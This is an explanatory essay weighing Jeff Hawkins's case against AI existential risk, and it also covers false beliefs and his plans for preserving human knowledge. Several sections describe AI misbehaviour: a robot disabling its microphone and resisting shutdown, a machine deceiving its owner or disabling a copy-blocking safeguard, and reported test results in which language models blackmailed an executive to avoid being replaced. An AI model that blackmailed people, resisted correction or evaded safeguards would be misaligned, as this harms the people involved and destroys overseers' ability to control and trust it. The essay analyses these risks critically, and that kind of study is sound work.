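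Members of Numenta's online forum proposed several remedies in *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a thread Byrnes started. One member suggested a Judge that learns alongside the neocortex, with an owner who rewards and punishes it. Byrnes imagined the owner holding a remote control with a "good" button. If the robot came to like the owner's approval, it could still deceive the owner whenever it expected not to get caught. If it came to like the owner pressing the button, it might force the owner to press it. If it simply came to like the button being pressed, it might kill the owner and press it itself. The robot would behave the same way during training in all three cases, so the engineer would have to look inside it to tell what it had come to like.

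Another member recommended giving machines several competing goals, as animals have, because many signals are harder to cheat than one. The same member expected the police and the army to have machines that would stop a rogue one. Byrnes asked what code would make the police machine obey its orders in letter and spirit. The member first suggested a reward for each rogue caught, but admitted that this had the same flaw as the share price.

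A third proposal, closer to Hawkins's picture, is to build only the map and let a person ask it questions. Such a machine would make predictions but have no goals. Someone on the forum pointed out, however, that even giving an answer means choosing one action over others. Byrnes once favoured this approach but lost confidence in it. He came to think that to solve hard problems, a system must choose which lines of thought to pursue, and that it needs some kind of reward to do this. He also doubted that people who want robots, as Hawkins does for his Mars plans, would settle for a machine that only answers questions.

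### Premise 3: goal misalignment needs two improbable things

Hawkins argues that goal misalignment becomes a catastrophe only if a machine accepts its first request, ignores all later ones, and can commandeer enough resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. He compares such a machine to a self-driving car that accepts a destination and then refuses to stop. A manufacturer would have to design the car to do this, and also to lock the doors and disconnect the brake pedal.

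Byrnes answers with an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which someone sends a robot to fetch coffee. In this example, the robot's engineers have solved the problem of giving it a goal, and its only goal is to fetch coffee.

1. The owner walks towards the robot to ask for tea instead.
2. The robot's model of the world predicts that after hearing this it will want to fetch tea, and that the coffee will never arrive.
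3. The Judge still values coffee, because nobody has changed it yet, so it rejects this future.
4. The artificial neocortex looks for another plan and proposes switching off the microphone. The robot will then not hear the request, and the coffee will arrive.
5. The Judge approves.

This robot ignores its owner, though nobody designed it to, because it can predict that a new instruction would prevent the result it currently values. Switching the robot off would also prevent that result, so it would resist being switched off for the same reason.

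Hawkins had replied to Russell's argument at a Numenta research meeting before the book came out. He found it hard to believe that a machine would carry on with an old objective after someone had given it a new one. He said that he might pursue something aggressively himself, but would stop if someone asked him to. Byrnes agrees that a machine would follow the new objective once it was in place, but argues that the danger comes earlier, while the machine can still prevent the change. Hawkins's willingness to stop also comes from his social instincts, which a machine would have only if someone worked out how to build them.

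A better goal would be "do whatever my owner wants". Byrnes accepts that this has none of the obvious faults of "fetch the coffee", but says that nobody knows how to install it reliably. He also thinks it is too strong to say that a machine with an objective will always find a way to stop people from interfering. To resist, a machine needs foresight, awareness of itself and its surroundings, and the ability to reason across many subjects, and researchers are trying to make machines safe by limiting each of these. So the coffee robot does not prove that disaster is likely, but it does show that designers may have to go out of their way to prevent resistance, not to cause it, as Hawkins assumes.

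The claim about resources is the stronger half of Hawkins's premise. He writes that a machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport to be unstoppable. He considers blackmail as a shortcut, for instance by a machine in charge of nuclear weapons, but answers that people already guard against this by requiring more than one person to launch a missile, and that they should take the same care with machines. Byrnes's share-price machine starts without such control. It copies itself across the internet, earns money and hires people for odd jobs whose purpose they do not know. This is possible in principle, but many steps would have to succeed without anyone noticing, and Byrnes does not estimate how likely that is.

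### Blackmail by language models

Four years after the book, in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested whether language models would use blackmail. It gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In the main experiment, the model had an ordinary goal, to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails showing that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

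Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of trials. The rate was 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some models resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement, even when the new model would have had the same goal. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, the models did not blackmail anyone. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced but did not eliminate it.

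The researchers deliberately made the situation artificial, leaving the model few other options and putting the compromising facts where it could hardly miss them. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the trials where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. The researchers knew of no such case in actual use. More recent incidents have happened outside invented firms. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems, according to a Reuters article (December 2026) about a Bloomberg report on planned EU investigations.

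These findings count against Hawkins's claim that a machine resists people only if a designer has made it do so, since none of the developers set out to build a machine that blackmails people. They are much weaker evidence against his claim that a machine would need control of resources to be an existential threat, because threatening one executive is far short of controlling the world's transport.

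Hawkins could object that language models are not the machines he wrote about. After the release of ChatGPT, he told Sima in *‘AI will not destroy humanity’* that chatbots know only the statistics of text, and that he still saw no direct existential risk from AI. A model trained on human writing may have learned blackmail from the many stories in which people, or fictional computers, fight for survival. A machine that learned by touching cups and opening doors would not have learned from those stories, so the percentages cannot be applied to it. Monty so far only chooses viewpoints that help it tell objects apart, so it provides no evidence either way.

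The reasoning behind the coffee robot applies better to the machines Hawkins describes. It requires a model that predicts the results of actions and something that ranks those results, and his Mars robots would have both. His objection also limits his own argument, because if his premises apply only to machines that nobody has built yet, they are no reason to feel reassured about the AI people use now.

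### Premise 4: knowledge takes time to acquire

Hawkins rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion because a machine must still learn about the world, however fast it thinks. Astronomers had to build a new kind of telescope and collect data for years to discover what planets orbit other stars, and they could not have done it by thought alone. Running a chip factory takes years of practice. An artificial neuroscientist that thought a million times faster than a human would still have to wait for laboratories to train rats.

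Hawkins allows that machines may learn faster than humans. He expects them to speed up science, though not a millionfold, and he makes an exception for mathematics, where progress needs little besides thinking. He also sees no obvious limit to the size of an artificial brain and imagines one with 150 million columns, a thousand times the human number. Greater size might bring deeper understanding, as it did from monkeys to humans, or only sharper senses, as in people with an unusually large primary visual region, who see finer detail but have no special powers.

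In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The result fits Hawkins's exception for mathematics. It required no physical experiments, so it does not show that machines can skip them in other fields.

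Progress in AI itself is a harder case for him. A language model's pretraining loss falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). The evaluation organisation METR calculated from that record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Because the test text was code, the figure does not measure knowledge of the physical world either.

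But an intelligence explosion begins with machines that improve machines, and AI research is closer to mathematics than to astronomy. Researchers write code, train models and test them on computers. The experiments use expensive chips and can take weeks, which limits the pace, but researchers don't have to wait for slow biological processes, such as an animal learning a maze. Hawkins's premise therefore gives good reason to doubt that a machine could suddenly master biology or manufacturing, but little reason to doubt that AI could quickly get better at AI research, which might then shorten the wait in other fields. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. That speedup would be far less than a millionfold but still extremely disruptive.

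Hawkins further argues that superhuman intelligence is impossible because no machine could surpass people at every task. He reasons that only the discoverer knows a new discovery at first, and nobody can be everywhere. This standard is too strict, since a machine could be dangerous without knowing the architecture of every city. In the previous chapter, he also says that machines have an advantage over people because what they learn can be copied. A construction robot might need years of training, but its owners could then copy what it had learned into a dozen others by the next day, and those copies could be in many places at once.

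### Self-replication and safeguards

Hawkins sees self-replication as the real danger. According to *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), he told an audience that year that AI was not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate was. In *A Thousand Brains*, he writes that anyone who wanted to kill all humans would do better to design a virus than an intelligent machine.

Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he did not expect robots to replicate, because they would need a factory that could build more factories, mine its own materials and find its own energy. He thought nobody would build one in the next hundred years. Fridman objected that companies profit from automating production and would keep pushing in that direction. Hawkins answered that society would have to regulate this, and that nobody should "ever, ever create a self-replicating system".

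Hawkins is right that replication and intelligence are different things, but they are easy to combine in software. A program needs only another computer to reproduce, whereas a robot needs a factory. Hawkins lists computer viruses among the dangerous replicators, and his construction robots share their training by copying it. An intelligent program with internet access might therefore be able to replicate. Instrumental convergence would also give it a reason to, because a machine with many copies is harder to switch off.

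Hawkins does want safeguards, and gives the example of his car, which obeys the pedals until it detects an obstacle and then brakes by itself. Byrnes supports building them but thinks the comparison misleading, because a car does not try to get round its brakes. If an engineer added a simple module to detect and block attempts by the machine to copy its own code, a machine with a reason to copy itself would look for ways to disable or deceive the module, and it would be far more intelligent than the module. The safeguard would last only if the machine also had the goal of keeping it working, which again requires someone to know how to install a goal. Otherwise engineers would need a barrier that no intelligence could get past. Marcus Hutter and colleagues have sketched one with nested airtight boxes, laser interlocks and radio-blocking Faraday cages, but a machine confined inside it could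 not build anything on Mars.

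## False beliefs and the risks that come from people

In the third part of *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues that human intelligence, unlike artificial intelligence, is an existential risk because people still have an old brain and their neocortex can learn things that are not true.

The second problem follows from his theory. The brain receives only electrical spikes, and those from the eye look the same as those from the skin. A person therefore perceives only the model that their columns have learned, and that model can be wrong. Hawkins says a belief is false when the model contains something that does not exist in the physical world. His simplest example is a phantom limb. After an amputation, the columns that modelled the arm remain, including the cells that represent its position, so the person still feels the arm, and it may itch or hurt.

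The neocortex normally corrects false beliefs when its predictions fail, and most phantom limbs fade within a few months. Hawkins therefore has to explain why other false beliefs last for centuries.

### Why false beliefs last and spread

He names three conditions:

1. People cannot experience the thing directly, so they rely on what others tell them.
2. Believers dismiss the evidence against it, and the belief usually supplies a reason for doing so.
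3. The belief encourages people to pass it on.

One of Hawkins's examples is the belief that vaccines cause autism. Parents can't observe whether this is true, because a child who shows signs of autism after a vaccination might have shown them anyway. Finding out requires a controlled study of many children, and believers can dismiss such studies by assuming that the scientists are ignorant or are hiding the facts for money. Nothing in a believer's own life contradicts the belief, so it isn't corrected in the usual way. Believers also feel obliged to warn other parents, because they think a warning could save children.

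Hawkins uses an imaginary history book to explain how false beliefs evolve. The book is full of errors, but it opens with instructions to ignore any evidence against it, help fellow believers, and banish or kill anyone who refuses to believe. A later edition adds that women should have as many children as possible and keep them out of schools that might criticise the book. More children grow up believing the new edition, so it replaces the old one, although it is no more accurate. Hawkins takes the idea from Richard Dawkins, who coined the word "meme" for something that replicates and evolves through culture as genes do through reproduction.

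The three conditions help explain why a belief survives, but they are a poor test of whether it is false, because true beliefs can meet two of them. Hawkins has never been to Havana and believes it exists because people he trusts have told him about it. People who think vaccines save lives have a reason to tell other parents, as do people who think vaccines are harmful. Only the second condition, ignoring contrary evidence, separates the two sides, and each accuses the other of it. Hawkins's answer is the scientific method, which he describes as actively looking for evidence against one's own beliefs.

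### How beliefs and drives become dangerous

According to Hawkins, the old brain was no threat to humanity for most of history. A tribe that killed its neighbours for their land did terrible harm, but only locally. People have since used the neocortex to invent technologies that can affect the whole planet, while those who control them still have drives that evolved for survival and reproduction. He writes that many autocrats mainly want wealth, sex and dominance, and that the populist movements behind them draw on racism and xenophobia.

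Hawkins worries about nuclear war, climate change and engineered diseases. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he added that a terrorist would not need much money to make a virus. He argues that false beliefs make each of these dangers worse. People who deny that climate change is a threat will not act to stop it, and just a few people who think the afterlife matters more than this life could start a nuclear war, expecting a reward for it.

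Some of Hawkins's examples are weak. He blames the old brain for the world's population growing from three billion in 1960 to almost eight billion, and says that it nearly always wins against the neocortex. Yet he also praises birth control as a way for the neocortex to get around the old brain, and notes that Japan's population is already falling. Belief in an afterlife fits his second condition badly, since he admits that no study has shown it to be false. To show that climate change could make Earth uninhabitable, he points out that Mars was once much more like Earth, but this shows only that a planet can become a desert, not that human pollution could cause it here.

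Hawkins's main point is that a small number of people can now do enormous harm, and nothing guarantees that they will be sensible or well informed. This point holds even if neither nuclear weapons nor climate change could end humanity, a question on which he accepts that people disagree.

### Can evidence change a false belief?

Hawkins writes that people who deny climate change are likely to change their minds after living through extreme weather or a flood. This fits his first condition, because they then experience the evidence directly. But few people will ever witness the evidence against a conspiracy theory, so believers usually have to be corrected in words.

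Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether conversation alone could change false beliefs. They asked 2,190 people who believed in conspiracy theories to discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. Each participant described a theory and the evidence for it, and the model responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It also appeared in people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and participants became less convinced of conspiracy theories they had not discussed. Costello and colleagues have since posted a data archive that they describe as a correction, and its summary reports the same results.

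Many psychologists had thought that people hold on to conspiracy theories because the theories matter to their identity or satisfy some need. Costello was also surprised by the result, according to Neuroscience News, but became less sceptical after reading the conversations. In every round, the model had given a very detailed, page-long explanation of why the theory was false, which few friends or relatives could do on demand.

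The same approach worked on much older beliefs. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested it on theories that have been central to anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries. Generations of believers have passed these theories on, so they resemble Hawkins's imaginary history book more closely than a recent rumour does.

The experiments fit Hawkins's view that the neocortex corrects itself when it encounters a clear error. They count against the idea that a viral belief prevents this correction, and suggest that many believers have never heard a good answer to their own reasons for believing. However, belief fell by 20 per cent, so most of it remained. The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas the typical believer Hawkins describes avoids opposing views. A chatbot can also do little to change beliefs such as belief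 in an afterlife, because there is no contrary evidence to present.

The method also depends on the chatbot's claims being true. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's claims as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But a government or a company could instruct a model to defend a false theory with equally long and personal replies. The listener usually couldn't check them, which would meet Hawkins's first condition. Language both spreads and corrects false beliefs, and a persuasive machine could do either on a large scale.

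### Does human risk make machine risk smaller?

At the end of the book, Hawkins calls the combination of the old brain and false beliefs "a real existential risk, far greater than the presumed threat of AI". His chapters on people cannot support the comparison, because a great danger from humanity's own drives would not make the danger from machines any smaller. To rank the two, Hawkins would need some estimate of each, and his low estimate for machines depends on his earlier argument that they have only the drives people give them.

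People's choices remain a source of danger. Hawkins himself says that greed, a desire for dominance and false beliefs often guide the people in charge of powerful technology. If he is right, some of them may well give machines bad goals. A dictator might want a machine that keeps him in power, or a company might build Steven Byrnes's share-price machine without thinking through what it could do.

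Well-meaning engineers can also be wrong about what they have built. As with Byrnes's reward button, they could not tell the machine's goals from its good behaviour in training, so their belief that it is safe would rest partly on indirect evidence. Their employer may profit from the machine and so have a reason to dismiss warnings. Hawkins expects false beliefs to persist in this sort of situation, though the belief that the machine is safe could still be true.

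Hawkins told Fridman that intelligent machines could also help people understand the risks they face and find solutions to problems such as climate change. This is plausible, but the benefit again depends on what people ask the machines to do.

### Uploading, merging and other ways out

Hawkins's most modest remedy is education. He wants everyone to learn that the brain builds a model of the world, that the model can be wrong, and that the old brain can take control. He told Fridman that two people who understood this would be less likely to hold a disagreement against each other and could look for ways to test their beliefs. He offers no evidence that such lessons work. The conspiracy experiments tested detailed answers to particular claims rather than general lessons about the brain.

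Hawkins also considers two popular ideas for escaping the limits of biology and rejects both as answers to existential risk. The first is to upload a mind by copying a brain into a computer. The copy would need to include about 100 billion neurons and several hundred trillion synapses. It would also need the old brain and a simulated body, since a neocortex that still expected a body might feel phantom pain everywhere. He thinks uploading is possible in theory but may never happen.

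Hawkins's main objection to copying a brain into a machine is that people would not like the result. Suppose a machine copies someone's brain without harming it. The copy wakes up, announces that it is alive, and suggests disposing of the old body. The original feels no different and does not want to die. The two then have different experiences and become different people, much as a child grows apart from a parent, and the original has not escaped death. The objection is strong for anyone who wants to live forever but weaker for anyone who wants humanity to survive, because the copies would still exist if Earth became uninhabitable.

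The second idea is to merge brains with computers, partly so that people can keep up with superintelligent machines. Hawkins supports implants for people with injuries, and notes that a few dozen electrodes can be enough to control a robotic arm. A full merger might need millions or billions of connections. On the podcast, he said that working out what each cell's signals mean would be harder than the surgery. Fridman thought the surgery would be harder, since a computer could learn to interpret the signals if surgeons could obtain clean ones. Hawkins also doubts that a merger is worthwhile, because the person would still have an old brain and a body that dies. He would rather build a separate intelligent machine and talk to it.

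Hawkins supports a colony on Mars, which would protect people from a disaster confined to Earth. But the colonists would take their old brains and false beliefs with them. He suggests that they might one day choose to edit their genes to become less aggressive, though he does not know whether this is possible.

### An estate plan for humanity

Since none of these measures guarantees survival, Hawkins wants people to decide what they would leave behind. He proposes storing an archive of human knowledge, such as a regularly updated copy of Wikipedia, on several satellites orbiting the Sun, where nobody could erase it. If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth, perhaps 50 million years later, it could retrieve the satellites and read the archive. Hawkins says people already have the technology to build the archive, but he does not say what material would keep the data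 readable for so long.

He also wants to tell other civilisations that humans existed. He expects intelligent life to be common in the galaxy but short-lived, so two civilisations would rarely exist at the same time. If the galaxy's ten billion years of suitable conditions were a six-hour party, a civilisation that lasted 10,000 years would be there for about a fiftieth of a second. A message would therefore have to outlast its senders, and radio is of little use for this because transmitters soon break down without maintenance.

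Astronomers find many planets by detecting that a star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it. Hawkins suggests putting objects into orbit that block a little sunlight in a pattern that no natural process would produce. They could keep doing this for millions of years without power or repairs.

Calum Chace, who criticised Hawkins's confidence about AI, found this the most interesting idea in the book but thinks contacting aliens is a thoroughly bad idea because nobody can predict what they would do. Hawkins replies that an attack would require several unlikely conditions. The aliens would have to be able to cross interstellar space, want something found only on Earth, and be unable to detect life here without a signal. They would also have to be hostile, and he thinks a civilisation old enough to travel between stars has probably overcome its aggression and false beliefs.

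The distances are a good reason to think an attack unlikely. The claim about aliens' character is a guess, because a species might also survive by destroying its rivals. The proposed signal would also be hard to withdraw, since it is meant to last without human help.

Chace also asks why nobody has seen such a signal from another civilisation. Perhaps telescopes have not been good enough, or nobody is out there. Hawkins could answer that astronomers have mostly looked for radio messages. But he expects other civilisations to reason as he does, and their signals would accumulate over millions of years. If better telescopes keep finding nothing, either intelligent life is rarer than he thinks or very few civilisations carry out the plan.

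### Genes or knowledge

The most ambitious part of the plan is to send intelligent machines to other stars, where they would preserve human knowledge and add to it. Hawkins regards them as humanity's offspring. They would need to repair and copy themselves, because some would break down on journeys lasting thousands of years. He admits that this ability will alarm people who fear AI, but replies that most intelligent machines will not have it.

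This reply does not remove the difficulty, because the machines Hawkins wants to send to the stars would replicate themselves, and he otherwise says nobody should build such machines. They could also evolve through small copying errors over many generations. If the launch went as planned, they would at least be far from Earth.

Hawkins presents the plan as part of a choice between serving genes and serving knowledge. Genes replicate without any goal, and no gene is better than another except at replicating. Knowledge has a direction, he argues, because Newton explained gravity better than anyone before him, Einstein improved on Newton, and nobody will go back. It also has end points, such as learning how big the Earth is. He therefore thinks knowledge is more worth preserving, though he says people can pursue both. Joel Deerwester, a reader who wrote about the book in 2024, recoiled from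 this choice and thought of his wife and children. He expected most people to recoil too.

Knowledge improves over time, but this does not show that it is worth more than the people who have it. Choosing to serve knowledge also fits badly with Hawkins's own theory, in which the neocortex is a map without goals. He writes of intelligence and its desire to understand the world, but elsewhere he lists curiosity among the functions of the old brain. If curiosity does belong to the old brain, serving knowledge means favouring one old-brain drive over others. A machine explorer would also need some equivalent of curiosity, which someone would have to design.

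Hawkins has kept to this view. According to a Siemens blog post from September 2021, he said the reason to build intelligent systems was to pass human knowledge on to machines, which could then spread it around the universe. In the New York Times, Tali Sharot described preparing for human extinction as part of his motive for developing "true" AI. He later discussed the subject with Daniel Faggella in *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*, an episode of a podcast series about which kinds of intelligence would deserve to steer the future after humans. When Fridman asked whether he would accept humanity's disappearance if its knowledge survived, Hawkins imagined the two of them as the last people on Earth and said he would feel better knowing that machines had already left with what people had learned.
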